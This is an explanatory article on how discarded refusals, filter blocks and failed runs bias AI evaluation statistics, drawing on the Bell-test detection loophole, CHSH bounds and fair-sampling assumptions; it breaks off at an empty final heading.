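# Fair-sampling assumptions in AI evaluations: how unrecorded refusals and failures distort measured correlations

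## Background: correlations, the CHSH inequality and evaluation runs

A fair-sampling assumption is that the runs with a recorded result are representative of all the runs started, at least in what the experiment measures. The name comes from Bell tests, experiments on pairs of particles in which detectors miss some particles and physicists compute statistics from the remaining pairs. Evaluations of AI models often rest on the same assumption. A researcher runs a model many times, discards the runs that gave no usable result, and reports how the remaining results vary with the prompt, the user described in the prompt, or the amount of reasoning allowed.

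### Attempted, recorded and lost runs

The discarded part can be large. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models how they would feel about renting a room to, working with or living near a person with a given mental-health history. The person was American in half the prompts and North Korean in the other half. One model, Llama 3.1, gave 60 responses for each nationality. The researchers identified 43 refusals for North Koreans and 20 for Americans by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and then checking by hand. Such audits usually drop refusals and score the rest, for example with a second language model that flags biased answers. For Llama, that leaves 17 responses about North Koreans to compare with 40 about Americans.

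| Term | Meaning | In the Llama runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | What the experimenter chooses for a run | The nationality in the prompt |
| Outcome | The value a run should yield, usually +1 or −1 | +1 if the judge flags the response as biased, −1 if not |
| Attempted run | A run that someone started, whether or not it gave a usable outcome | 120 |
| Recorded run | An attempted run whose outcome enters the reported statistic | 57 |
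| Lost run | An attempted run that the statistic leaves out, for whatever reason | 63 |
| Recorded rate | Recorded runs as a share of attempted runs | 28% for North Korean prompts, 67% for American ones |

Postselection means computing a statistic only on the runs that gave a usable outcome. In the audit, a judge built on Llama 3.1 flagged North Korean responses at 2.38 times the rate of American ones, counting the scored responses of all three models. Llama refused 63 times and the other two models never refused, so this ratio is based on 137 of 180 North Korean responses and 160 of 180 American ones. It does not reflect the refusals, and the recorded responses alone cannot show what Llama would have written in their place.

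Refusals are one of several ways to lose a run:

- In a refusal, the model replies only to decline the task.
- In a provider block, a filter at the company that serves the model stops the exchange.
- In a timeout, the run reaches its time limit before the model has submitted an answer.
- In a crash, the software or the machine fails partway, for instance because memory runs out.
- An unreadable answer is one that the scoring program cannot turn into an outcome, such as a blank line where the task asked for A or B.
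- In a grader failure, the answer exists but the grading gives no verdict, because two graders disagree or because a model acting as judge declines to rule.

Researchers separate these kinds differently. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sorted 11,528 model calls before scoring any of them and used separate classes for deflections and hedges, which another project might count as refusals or as answers. Graders also differ in how often they decline items. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models as judges, one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none of them.

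The share of runs that an evaluation loses can vary widely between models. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents predict the results of laboratory experiments, and scored 1,155 of 1,300 runs on its public tasks. Of the 145 lost runs, 130 were safety refusals, and 125 of those came from a single provider's biological-risk filter acting on two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This left Opus 5.5 with scores on 44 of the 100 tasks and Fable 5.1 with scores on 30. GPT-6 Astra, run at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, had scores on all 100 tasks at both settings. Comparing its two effort levels on these tasks therefore requires no assumption about lost runs, while comparing Fable 5.1 with almost any other model does.

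Even when few responses are lost overall, the losses can be concentrated in a few items. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 225 short dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and repeated every dilemma 30 or 50 times. Eleven of the models also received the dilemmas in Russian. Unusable responses, nearly all of them unreadable outputs rather than refusals, made up 1.79% of the English responses and 2.07% of the Russian ones. This loss is probably harmless for most models, but in 38 cases a model gave no usable answer to an English dilemma in any run. At 30 runs a case, these account for 1,140 of the 2,658 lost English runs. Three models have no score on 11 of the 225 dilemmas.

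### Three measures of how outcomes vary

Most evaluations report the difference or ratio between two rates, such as how often a judge flags responses under each of two settings. This needs only one outcome per run. Bell tests use a measure, E, that needs two outcomes from the same run, each +1 or −1. The lecture notes *Quantum information* (Scarani, 2009) define E as the probability that the outcomes match minus the probability that they differ. This equals the average of their product, since the product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. E ranges from −1, where the outcomes always differ, to +1, where they always match. In an AI evaluation, the two outcomes might be two judges' verdicts on one response, or the answers of two copies of a model to two related questions.

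Physicists call E a correlation, although it is not the correlation coefficient of statistics (Pearson's r). That coefficient first subtracts from each outcome its own average and then divides by the spread. For outcomes of ±1 with averages m₁ and m₂,

r = (E − m₁m₂) / √((1 − m₁²)(1 − m₂²)).

E equals Pearson's r when both averages are zero, but otherwise the two can differ widely. *Assumptions Underlying Bell's Inequalities* therefore warns that physicists' use of "correlation" for E is not fully rigorous. Suppose two judges each flag 10% of responses, independently and at random. They agree on 82% of responses (81% that neither flags and 1% that both do), so E = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Pearson's r is zero, which better describes independent judges, since an E of 0.64 means only that their verdicts usually match.

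A difference in rates is related to both measures. If the setting itself is coded as +1 or −1 and each setting has the same number of runs, the average product of setting and outcome equals the difference between the two rates of +1 outcomes. Uneven losses break this equality, and can distort one measure without affecting another. For example, if the judge had flagged exactly 10% of Llama's recorded runs under each setting, 17 under one and 40 under the other (10% is impossible with 17 responses, but it simplifies the arithmetic), the difference in rates and Pearson's r would both be zero. The average product would still be about 0.32, because there are more American runs than North Korean ones.

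### A Bell test and its local models

In a Bell test, a source sends out two particles, usually photons, to two measuring stations some distance apart. At each station an experimenter or a random-number generator picks one of two settings. For photons a setting is typically the angle of a polarising filter. The station then returns one outcome, +1 or −1. The left station's settings are a and a′, the right station's b and b′. After many runs the experimenters bring their records together, sort the runs by the pair of settings, and calculate E for each of the four pairs. The CHSH value, which takes its name from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published the inequality in 1969, combines the four:

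S = E(a,b) + E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) − E(a′,b′).

S tests one kind of explanation for the correlations. Scarani lists only two ordinary mechanisms that could make distant outcomes agree. The first is communication, where information about the setting on one side reaches the other side in time to affect the outcome there. Experimenters can rule this out by choosing the settings so late that the information would have to travel faster than light. The second is a plan that both particles carry from the source. A local model is an explanation of this second kind, in which each side's outcome depends only on its own setting and on information the two sides shared beforehand.

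The shared information, which physicists write as λ, must also be independent of the settings. This is a mild assumption in a physics laboratory, provided that something unconnected with the source picks the settings, but it is much less safe for a language model. Sienicki (2026), commenting on one language-model experiment, points out that the settings are part of the prompt, which shapes the internal state that produces the answer, so a CHSH value calculated from prompts is not by itself a Bell test.

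Local models can produce strong correlations. If the two particles in each pair leave the source with opposite instructions for every possible measurement, then equal settings always give opposite outcomes and E = −1. A single strong correlation therefore cannot rule out local models. The CHSH inequality limits how four values of E can combine in any local model.

### The CHSH inequality

A local model fixes four outcomes for each run, one for every setting, and the run reveals two of them. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026) compares this with medical statistics, where researchers reason about how a patient would have fared under the treatment that the patient did not receive. Let the letters a, a′, b and b′ now stand for the four outcomes themselves. Then in every run

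ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′) = +2 or −2.

The reason is that b and b′ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is ±2. If they are opposite, it is the other way round. An average of numbers that are all +2 or −2 lies between −2 and 2, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so every local model satisfies

−2 ≤ S ≤ 2.

This is the CHSH inequality. It also holds for local models with randomness after the particles leave the source, because any such model is a mixture of models with fixed lists, and averaging over those models cannot give a value outside their range.

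Quantum mechanics predicts larger values of S. For two particles in a suitable entangled state (a joint state that no description of the separate particles can reproduce), and with well-chosen angles, each of the four terms in S contributes 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a total of 2√2, or about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum system can exceed this total. Arithmetically, S could be as large as 4, since each E lies between −1 and 1. The stations can reach 4 if they communicate. The left station always returns +1, and the right station returns +1 except when the settings are a′ and b′, when it returns −1. The right station's output then depends on the left station's setting, which a local model forbids.

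### Four averages over the same runs

The proof contains a step that is easy to pass over. It adds four averages as if all of them covered the same runs, whereas an experiment measures each one on different runs. Gill (2012), in *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, makes this visible with a spreadsheet. Each row is a run and holds the four numbers a, a′, b and b′. Two coin tosses per row decide which of the left-hand numbers and which of the right-hand numbers the experimenter sees, so a row reveals just one of its four products. Here is a spreadsheet of this kind with only four rows:

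| Run | a | a′ | b | b′ | ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ | Settings drawn | Product seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | a, b | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | a, b′ | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | a′, b | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | a′, b′ | −1 |

Every row obeys the rule, and S is 1 over the full table. The experimenter, who sees only one product per row, calculates 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4. With so few runs, this happens by chance. Larsson (2014), in *Loopholes in Bell Inequality Tests of Local Realism*, calculates that if all the outcomes are fair coin tosses, a single run for each pair of settings gives S = 4 one time in sixteen. More runs fix this problem when coin tosses pick the settings and the experimenter records every row. The rows used to calculate E(a,b) and each of the other three averages are then random samples of the full table. As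 the table grows, the four samples become more alike, and the calculated S approaches the value for the full table.

Lost rows remove that guarantee. If a row's chance of being lost depends on both the settings drawn and the numbers in the row, E(a,b) and E(a,b′) describe different populations of runs, however many runs there are. Larsson's review explains that averages over different subsets do not add up to the average of a sum. The proof of the bound of 2 needs that addition, so undetected particles can let a local model exceed the bound. The audit by Kashif and colleagues also compares averages over different subsets. Its flag rates for the two nationalities, pooled across all three models, come from 137 North Korean and 160 American responses, but each rate is used to represent 180.

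## How undetected particles can imitate a CHSH violation

In 1970 the physicist Philip Pearle published a local model that matches the predictions of quantum mechanics if some particles go undetected and the experimenter leaves those runs out. Physicists call this the detection loophole. It allows S to exceed 2 on the recorded pairs even though a local model produced them all. No experiment with photons avoided it until 2013. A much simpler model, which can be followed without quantum mechanics, shows how the loophole works.

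### A local model that gives S = 4

In each run, the source gives both particles the same two pieces of information. One is a random sign r, either +1 or −1. The other is a random guess about the setting that the right station will use, b or b′. The outcomes then follow two rules:

- The left station returns r, except when its setting is a′ and the guess is b′. In that case it returns −r.
- The right station returns r if its setting matches the guess. Otherwise it returns nothing, as if its detector had missed the particle.

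Neither rule refers to the setting at the other station, so this is a local model. The shared information takes four forms, all equally common:

| Sign r | Guess | Left at a | Left at a′ | Right at b | Right at b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | b | +1 | +1 | +1 | none |
| −1 | b | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |
| +1 | b′ | +1 | −1 | none | +1 |
| −1 | b′ | −1 | +1 | none | −1 |

If the experimenter discards every run with a missing outcome, only the runs with the guess b remain when the right station uses b. The two outcomes match in all of them, so E(a,b) and E(a′,b) are both 1. When the right station uses b′, only the runs with the guess b′ remain. In these runs, the outcomes match when the left station uses a and differ when it uses a′, so E(a,b′) = 1 and E(a′,b′) = −1. Therefore S = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, the largest value arithmetically possible, even though the stations have not communicated.

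As with the lost rows of the spreadsheet, the four correlations cover different runs. E(a,b) describes the runs with one guess, and E(a,b′) describes the runs with the other. Larsson observes that the usual notation obscures this, because physicists usually write E(a,b) instead of E(a,b | both particles detected).

Assigning a value to each missing outcome removes the violation. In the top row of the table, a, a′ and b are all +1, so ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ equals 1 + b′ + 1 − b′, which is 2 whatever value replaces the missing b′. The other rows also give 2. For instance, if the experimenter codes each missing outcome as 0, all four correlations halve and S falls from 4 to 2.

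This bias does not show in the recorded rate, which is 50% for all four pairs of settings, or in each station's results, where half of the recorded outcomes are +1. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that every prompt lost the same share of runs cannot rule out bias, because the kinds of run lost may still differ between prompts.

### Spreading the losses over both stations

In a real experiment, it would look odd if one station detected every particle and the other missed half of them, but a shared coin toss can hide the difference. On heads, the model works as before, and on tails, the stations swap roles, so the source guesses the left station's setting and the left station returns nothing when the guess is wrong. S is still 4, because the outcomes in every recorded pair match unless the settings are a′ and b′, when they differ. Each station now detects its particle in 3/4 of runs, and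 both do so in 1/2. If one station detects its particle, the other therefore does too with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

The guessing model is still peculiar in that at least one station detects a particle in every run. Gisin and Gisin, in *A local hidden variable model of quantum correlation exploiting the detection loophole*, removed the same peculiarity from their own model by letting both particles go undetected in one run out of nine. Doing this in the guessing model lowers each station's detection rate to 8/9 × 3/4 = 2/3 and the rate of double detections to 8/9 × 1/2 = 4/9. Because 4/9 is the square of 2/3, the losses look exactly like those of two independent detectors that each miss a third of their particles.

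In the model of Gisin and Gisin, which involves no guess at the setting, the two particles carry arrows that point in opposite random directions. Each outcome depends on whether the arrow points along the measurement direction or against it. One station detects its particle less often the closer the arrow is to perpendicular to that direction. If every particle were detected, the model would satisfy the CHSH inequality. With the losses, the recorded correlation equals minus the cosine of the angle between the two settings, as quantum mechanics predicts, and S reaches 2.83. A physicist would distrust S = 4, which quantum mechanics does not allow, but 2.83 is the value a good experiment should give.

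More settings make the guess harder. Massar and Pironio's *Violation of local realism vs detection efficiency* shows that, with M settings at each station, the guessing model can imitate independent losses as long as each station detects no more than 2/(M + 1) of its particles. That limit is 2/3 for two settings and 1/2 for three. For outcomes with two values, Cope's *The Binary-Outcome Detection Loophole* (2020) raises the limit to 4/(M + 4), or 57% for three settings, by preparing the model for two settings at once.

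Cope is interested in security. Some cryptographic protocols use a Bell violation as evidence that nobody has programmed the devices in advance. If the users ignore failed runs, a dishonest supplier can sell them devices that fail whenever a guess is wrong. *Detection-Loophole-Free Test of Quantum Nonlocality, and Applications* (Christensen, McCusker and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments that deliberately used the loophole to fake a violation, so the threat is practical.

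### How far losses can raise S

Fewer losses leave less room for imitation. For each pair of settings, take the probability that the left station has a detection when the right one does, and the probability that the right station has one when the left does. Let η be the smallest of all these numbers. Every local model then satisfies

|S| ≤ 4/η − 2

on the recorded pairs. The reasoning starts from the runs in which both stations would have detected their particles at either setting. The CHSH inequality holds for these complete runs. Suppose they make up at least a share δ of the recorded runs for every pair of settings. They can then contribute at most 2δ to S, while the remaining runs can add at most 1 − δ to each of the four correlations. Therefore

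S ≤ 2δ + 4(1 − δ) = 4 − 2δ.

How small δ can be depends on η. A run recorded at a and b is incomplete if the left station would have missed its particle at a′ or the right station would have missed its particle at b′. Among all runs with a detection on the right at b, the left station would miss at a′ in at most a fraction 1 − η and detects at a in at least a fraction η. Misses at a′ can therefore affect at most (1 − η)/η of the recorded runs. The same limit applies to misses at b′, so δ is at least 1 − 2(1 − η)/η = 3 − 2/η. Substituting this into 4 − 2δ gives an upper limit of 4/η − 2 for S, and reversing the signs of one station's outcomes gives the same limit for −S.

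| Smallest conditional detection probability (η) | Largest S for a local model | Share of runs in which the model guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0% |
| 95% | 2.21 | 19% |
| 90% | 2.44 | 36% |
| 82.84% | 2.83 | 59% |
| 75% | 3.33 | 80% |
| 66.67% | 4.00 | 100% |

The last column describes a local model that reaches the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be tightened. It follows the two-sided guessing model in the stated share of runs. In all other runs both stations return r, which gives S = 2 without losses. The bound is a worst case, and ordinary detector faults may fall well short of it.

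At η = 82.84% the limit equals 2√2, the quantum maximum. Below that efficiency, no value of S that quantum mechanics permits can rule out local models if the experimenter uses only recorded pairs. Early photon experiments had far lower efficiencies. A 1998 test by Weihs and colleagues found S = 2.73 ± 0.02 with a detection efficiency of about 5%, according to the review *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (Sarubi, Zamora and colleagues, 2026). At 5%, the formula gives a limit of 78, although S cannot exceed 4. The result was more than 30 standard deviations above 2, which rules out chance as the explanation, but ruling out local models still required a fair-sampling assumption.

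Anupam Garg and David Mermin derived the formula in 1987 by assuming that each station detects particles with the same probability η at every setting and that losses at the two stations are independent. In 1998 Larsson removed both assumptions by using conditional probabilities. An experimenter can estimate these probabilities from the fraction of detections at one station that have a partner at the other, without knowing how many pairs the source emitted.

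### Counting missing outcomes instead of discarding them

The other way to deal with losses is to keep the incomplete runs. In 1969, Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt considered a design that counts a detection as +1 and a non-detection as −1. They saw that it would fail with the equipment of the time, because the −1 outcomes would far outnumber the +1 outcomes. They therefore assumed that the detected photons were a fair sample of those that had passed the polarising filters. In the first Bell experiment, which Stuart Freedman and John Clauser ran in 1972, the detectors registered about one photon in 600.

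In 1971 John Bell gave a new proof of the inequality that allows any outcome between −1 and +1, and he used it to code a missing outcome as 0. The bound of 2 then holds again for all runs, with no assumption about which particles go missing. However, if each station independently detects a share η of its particles, every quantum correlation is multiplied by η². The largest quantum value becomes 2.83η², which exceeds 2 only when η is above 84.09%.

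The share of particles an experiment must detect depends on how it codes missing outcomes. For one form of the inequality, Sarubi and colleagues calculated this threshold when missing outcomes are merged with one of the two ordinary values. It was 67% when the two stations used opposite values and 84% when they used the same value. Merging is valid, but it can discard evidence that would be kept by treating a missing outcome as a third value. *How Likely Are You to Observe Non-locality with Imperfect Detection Efficiency* (2025) compared the third value with other codings for randomly chosen settings and found that it gave an equal or greater chance of a violation in every case.

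In 1974 Clauser and Horne replaced correlations with the probabilities of +1 outcomes. Let P(a,b) be the probability that both stations return +1 at those settings, and P(a) the probability that the left station does so at a, whatever happens on the right. Local models satisfy

P(a,b) + P(a,b′) + P(a′,b) − P(a′,b′) ≤ P(a) + P(b).

A missing outcome counts as not +1, so the formula needs neither postselection nor a correction for losses. Independent losses multiply the joint probabilities on the left by η² and the single probabilities on the right by η. For the quantum state that gives the largest S, the left side is about 1.21η² and the right side is η. A violation therefore requires η above 82.84%, the same figure as before.

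Philippe Eberhard found in 1993 that weakly entangled states do better, although they give a smaller S when every particle is detected. Christensen and colleagues explain that with such a state, the experimenter can pick a and b so that +1 outcomes are rare at those settings, which keeps the right side of the inequality small, and then pick a′ and b′ to make the left side as large as possible. These states allow a violation whenever η exceeds 2/3, the Eberhard threshold. Close to this threshold, all the probabilities in the inequality approach zero, and a little background noise is enough to hide the violation.

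A general result explains why the threshold equals the detection rate of the two-sided guessing model. Branciard (2010), in *Detection Loophole in Bell experiments*, mapped every correlation that a local model can produce after postselection, for two settings and two outcomes at each station. If each station detects at most 2/3 of its particles, local models can imitate any correlation that does not let the stations send each other messages. The general condition for ruling out local models is η₁ + η₂ < 3η₁η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the detection rates of the two stations. If one station detects every particle, the other must detect more than 1/2, and 1/2 is the detection rate of the one-sided guessing model.

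An experiment with 75% detection efficiency can therefore rule out local models, even though they can reach S = 3.33 at that efficiency in the table above. The table covers only pairs in which both particles were detected, while the Clauser–Horne inequality also uses detections without a partner, which postselection discards.

### Knowing that an attempt took place

Experimenters can code a missing outcome as 0 only if they know a run took place. In many photon experiments, the source emits pairs at random moments. If both detectors miss a pair, neither station records it, so the experimenters don't know how many zeros to include in the average. Larsson's review traces the remedy, a signal that a pair has been emitted, to Bell, whose 1971 coding implicitly required one and who later made the requirement explicit.

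Experiments with such a signal are called event-ready or heralded. Each signal opens a run, and that run stays in the data whatever the stations then return. If the signal cannot depend on the settings, the runs it opens are of the same kind for all four pairs of settings, so source failures before the signal do no harm, however frequent they are. The setting may have affected a loss after the signal, so the analysis has to include that loss. An AI evaluation can easily have an equivalent signal if its software logs each run before sending the prompt.

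The Clauser–Horne inequality can be used without the missing signal. Moving all its terms to one side leaves a bound of zero. A run in which neither station detects anything then contributes nothing, so the experimenter can use raw counts without knowing how many such runs occurred. Szangolies, Kampermann and Bruß use this property in *Device-Independent Bounds on Detection Efficiency*, but caution that the method in its simple form requires equal numbers of measurements under the different settings. If the source emitted more particle pairs under one combination of settings than under another, the raw counts would not be comparable.

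### Experiments that closed the loophole

The first CHSH test to record a result in every run used trapped ions rather than photons. In 2001 Rowe and colleagues obtained S = 2.25 ± 0.03 from two ions. However, the ions were only three thousandths of a millimetre apart, so a signal had ample time to pass between them during the measurement. Photons travel easily to distant stations, but detectors missed too many of them until superconducting sensors improved.

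*Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the fair-sampling assumption* (Giustina, Mech and colleagues, 2012; published in *Nature* in 2013) reported overall efficiencies of 73.77% at one station and 78.59% at the other, including losses in the source and optical fibres as well as in the detectors. The researchers used a weakly entangled state and measured for 300 seconds at each of the four pairs of settings. Each station needed only one detector, for the +1 outcome, because the inequality treats −1 and "undetected" alike. The joint counts on the left side of the inequality totalled 3,343,298, exceeding the 3,216,583 single counts on the right by 126,715, or 69 standard deviations.

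Christensen and colleagues reached an efficiency of 75% ± 2% and a violation of 7.7 standard deviations. Their laser fired in short bursts, and each burst counted as one trial, so the number of trials at each pair of settings was known. Nearly all of the roughly 111 million trials were empty. At setting a, the left station registered a photon in only 0.17% of trials. This rate is far below the 75% efficiency mostly because a burst seldom produced a pair that could give +1 at that setting.

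The two groups disagreed about who had closed the loophole first. Christensen and colleagues objected that the rival experiment ran its laser continuously and so had no well-defined trials, which left the matching of detections into pairs by their timing open to exploitation. They also objected that it did not choose its settings at random, so a slow drift in the equipment could produce a false violation. Later analyses partly answered these objections. *Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the coincidence-time loophole* (2013) showed that the data still violate the inequality without an assumption about the matching. *On 'Bell violation using entangled photons without the fair-sampling assumption'* (2013) showed that changes in the rate of pair production could not explain the result. The lack of random settings remained a weakness, as listed in Larsson's review.

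Neither experiment ruled out communication between the stations. In 2015 Hensen and colleagues dealt with both problems at once, using an event-ready design described by Sarubi and colleagues. Two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart each held an electron whose spin would be measured. Each electron was entangled with a photon, and the two photons travelled to a station in between. A joint detection there signalled that the two electrons were entangled. If a photon was lost on the way, there was no signal and no run started. Once a run had started, measuring the electrons' spins almost always gave an outcome. Fast random-number generators chose the settings too late for one side to influence the other.

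The experiment collected 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, which is about two standard deviations above 2, compared with 69 in the photon experiment. The 69 standard deviations make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't protect against selection, as the event-ready design does. Two photon experiments of the same year protected against both. A group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology detected more than 74% of its photons and reported a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ that a local model would do as well by chance. *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (Giustina, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) also closed the main loopholes together, with efficiencies of 78.6% and 76.2% and a corresponding probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

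### Inferring the detection rate from the data

If low efficiency makes a genuine violation impossible, then a genuine violation is evidence of high efficiency. *Quantitative and Optimal Device-Independent Lower Bounds on Detection Efficiency* (Ghosal, Patra and Bierhorst, 2025) quantifies what a buyer can learn about two detectors of unknown quality from the size of a CHSH violation. The violation must be calculated from all runs, with missing outcomes coded as one of the two values, because the guessing model could produce a violation in postselected runs.

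Any violation implies a detector efficiency above 2/3, and larger violations require higher efficiencies: at least 80.1% for S = 2.09, 84.2% for S = 2.18 and 87.1% for S = 2.26. The researchers found these figures by searching for quantum states and settings that produce a given S with the least efficient detectors. They then used a separate method to calculate a lower limit for every quantum experiment of this type. The two sets of results agreed to four decimal places, so the true minimums can be hardly any lower. The figures assume that both detectors are equally efficient and that the stations cannot communicate. False detections, in which a detector fires without a photon, raise the required efficiency further, by an amount the researchers also calculated.

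Szangolies and colleagues had earlier certified high efficiencies by constructing an inequality from the observed counts, instead of fixing one in advance, and allowing more than two settings at each station. In one of their examples, with six settings on one side and five on the other, any violation, however small, guarantees an efficiency above 86%. The method of Ghosal and colleagues needs only the standard two settings, which are easier to arrange in a laboratory.

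Both methods depend on quantum mechanics. Szangolies and colleagues point out that classical physics offers no equivalent, because someone can always fake a device's efficiency by varying the source's rate or programming detections in advance. The outcomes of an AI evaluation are classical data, so they cannot be used to certify what fraction of runs was recorded. That fraction has to come from a log of attempted runs.

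## When the recorded runs give a biased correlation

The bias in a recorded correlation depends on how a run's chance of being lost varies with its setting, its item or particle, and the outcome it would have had. A log of attempted runs gives the recorded rate, but that rate does not determine whether the correlation is right. An evaluation can give a correct result after losing 95% of its runs or a misleading one after losing 5%.

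### Three forms of the fair-sampling assumption

The earliest version is the 1969 assumption of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt about photons that pass the polarising filters. Passing a filter counts as +1 and being stopped by it as −1. As Larsson explains, they assumed that when both photons of a pair pass, the probability that both detectors register them is the same for all settings:

P(both +1, both detected) = c × P(both +1).

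The constant c can be small, but it must not change with the settings. This version covers only pairs with two +1 outcomes, because a photon that the filter stops never reaches a detector.

The modern version covers all four combinations of outcomes. For any outcomes x and y,

P(x, y, both detected) = c × P(x, y).

Adding the four combinations shows that c is the recorded rate. Dividing by c shows that the recorded pairs have the same distribution of outcomes as all pairs, so the CHSH inequality holds for the recorded pairs of any local model. A constant recorded rate is necessary for the assumption but not sufficient, as the guessing model shows.

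*Fair-sampling assumption is not necessary for testing local realism* (Berry, Jeong and colleagues, 2010) showed that both versions are stricter than necessary. It first considers losses that depend on the particles' state but not on the settings. The recorded pairs are then unrepresentative of what the source emits, but they are the same kind of pairs at every setting, so the inequality still applies to them. Physicists sometimes cause such losses deliberately. Procrustean entanglement concentration removes pairs according to their state, regardless of the settings, and the remaining pairs violate Bell inequalities more strongly.

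The third version also lets the loss depend on the settings, provided that it factorises. Each station's chance of detecting its particle must be a function of the setting times a function of the hidden variable λ:

η(a,λ) = f(a) × g(λ).

Suppose a station at setting a detects 90% of one kind of particle and 60% of another. The loss factorises if changing the setting to a′ halves both rates, to 45% and 30%, but not if it halves only the second, leaving 90% and 30%.

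### Why factorised loss preserves the bound of 2

Berry and colleagues proved that factorised loss is sufficient by reweighting the hidden variable. Let p(λ) be the share of all pairs that carry the value λ, and let R(a,b) be the recorded rate at settings a and b. Among the recorded pairs, the share that carry λ is

q(λ | a,b) = p(λ) × η₁(a,λ) × η₂(b,λ) / R(a,b),

where η₁ and η₂ are the detection probabilities of the left and right stations. If both factorise, f₁(a) × f₂(b) appears in the numerator. It also appears in R(a,b), which is the sum of the numerator over all values of λ. The two cancel, and what remains does not depend on the settings:

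q(λ) = p(λ) × g₁(λ) × g₂(λ) / (the sum of the same product over all λ).

If a source emitted each λ with frequency q(λ) and perfect detectors measured it, the results would therefore have exactly the recorded statistics. Such an experiment has no losses, so a local model of it obeys every Bell inequality, including CHSH.

To show that the condition is also necessary, Berry and colleagues calculated how large S can be for given losses. For each λ, take the smallest of its four shares q(λ | a,b), one for each pair of settings, and add these minimums over all λ. The total measures how much the four recorded populations overlap, and

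|S| ≤ 4 − 2 × overlap.

Some local model with those losses reaches the limit. In the guessing model, the pairs recorded at b and at b′ carry different guesses, so the overlap is zero and the limit is 4. The limit is 2 only when the overlap is complete, that is, when the four populations are identical. Berry and colleagues show that this requires factorised loss if no detection probability is zero. Zeros are an exception because, if the left station never detects a certain kind of pair, the right station's detection of those pairs can vary with its setting without changing which pairs are recorded.

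The theorem shows that the limit of 2 is not guaranteed when losses do not factorise. Some local model with the same losses exceeds 2, but many others stay below it. Orsucci, Bancal and colleagues (2019) calculated in *How post-selection affects device-independent claims under the fair sampling assumption* that the error in the recorded statistics grows in proportion to the departure from factorisation, so small departures cause only small errors.

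Outcome data can sometimes refute factorised loss but can never confirm it. For example, if loss factorises, then R(a,b) × R(a′,b′) equals R(a,b′) × R(a′,b), so recorded rates that break this equality rule out factorised loss. But the equality can also hold when loss does not factorise, as in the guessing model, where all four rates are 50%.

### The same mix of items and the intended mix

In an AI evaluation, the item takes the place of the hidden variable. An item is whatever the researcher repeats under several settings, such as a question, a dilemma or a programming task. If the recorded rate is a function of the setting times a function of the item, then an item's share of the recorded runs is the same under every setting.

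If a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly at any reasoning effort, its true accuracy is 60%. The table uses the detection rates from above to show what an evaluator would see if 90% of easy runs and 60% of hard ones were recorded at low effort.

| Effort | Easy runs recorded | Hard runs recorded | Easy share of recorded runs | Recorded accuracy |
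|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| High, if the loss factorises | 45% | 30% | 60% | 64% |
| High, if it does not | 90% | 30% | 75% | 70% |

With factorised loss, the evaluator correctly finds that effort makes no difference. Without factorised loss, accuracy appears to rise by six percentage points because more of the hard questions have dropped out. Two populations that differ this much have an overlap of 85% in the formula for S. If the four pairs of settings in a CHSH test differed by the same amount, a local model could reach an S of 2.3.

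The table also shows that factorised loss makes the comparison between efforts fair but can still bias the accuracy itself, which is 64% at both efforts when it should be 60%. Factorised loss ensures that all settings are compared on the same mix of items, but not that this mix is the intended one, so an evaluator has to check the two separately.

The error in the mix can be large even if the setting has no effect on the losses at all. Take two equally common types of item, with a correlation of +1 for one type and −1 for the other. The true average is 0. If the evaluation records 90% of runs on the first type and 30% on the second, under every setting, the recorded average is

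(0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1)) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

Orsucci and colleagues draw the same distinction for quantum experiments. Under weak fair sampling, their term for factorised loss, the recorded data describe a filtered version of the particles' state. Under strong fair sampling, the chance of detection does not depend on the state, so the data describe what the source emits. They recommend the weak form as the default because real experiments rarely satisfy the strong one. The weak form is enough for testing local models, since a violation in any population of pairs rules them out. An evaluator who wants a model's average over a chosen benchmark needs the strong form or a correction.

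Evaluators can often correct this bias because they know which item each run used, whereas nobody can observe λ. In their main analysis, Didenko and colleagues calculate the share of each answer separately for every dilemma and then average over the dilemmas, so a dilemma with 10 usable responses counts as much as one with 30. In the example with correlations of +1 and −1, this method gives the true average of 0. They also tried pooling all usable responses, which gives more weight to dilemmas with fewer losses, and dropping dilemmas with fewer than five usable runs, which can mean that different models are scored on different sets of dilemmas.

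Averaging by item fails when the chance of losing a response depends on what the model would have answered. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a series of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. It ran each item 10 times per condition and analyzed the share of "no" verdicts for each item. It excluded the 7.09% of responses that the scoring program could not read, most of them from two models that produced malformed or long conditional answers. A model may be closer to "no" when it gives a long conditional answer than when it answers the same item plainly. The readable answers would then misrepresent that item, and adding more runs would not correct this.

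### When the loss depends on the behaviour

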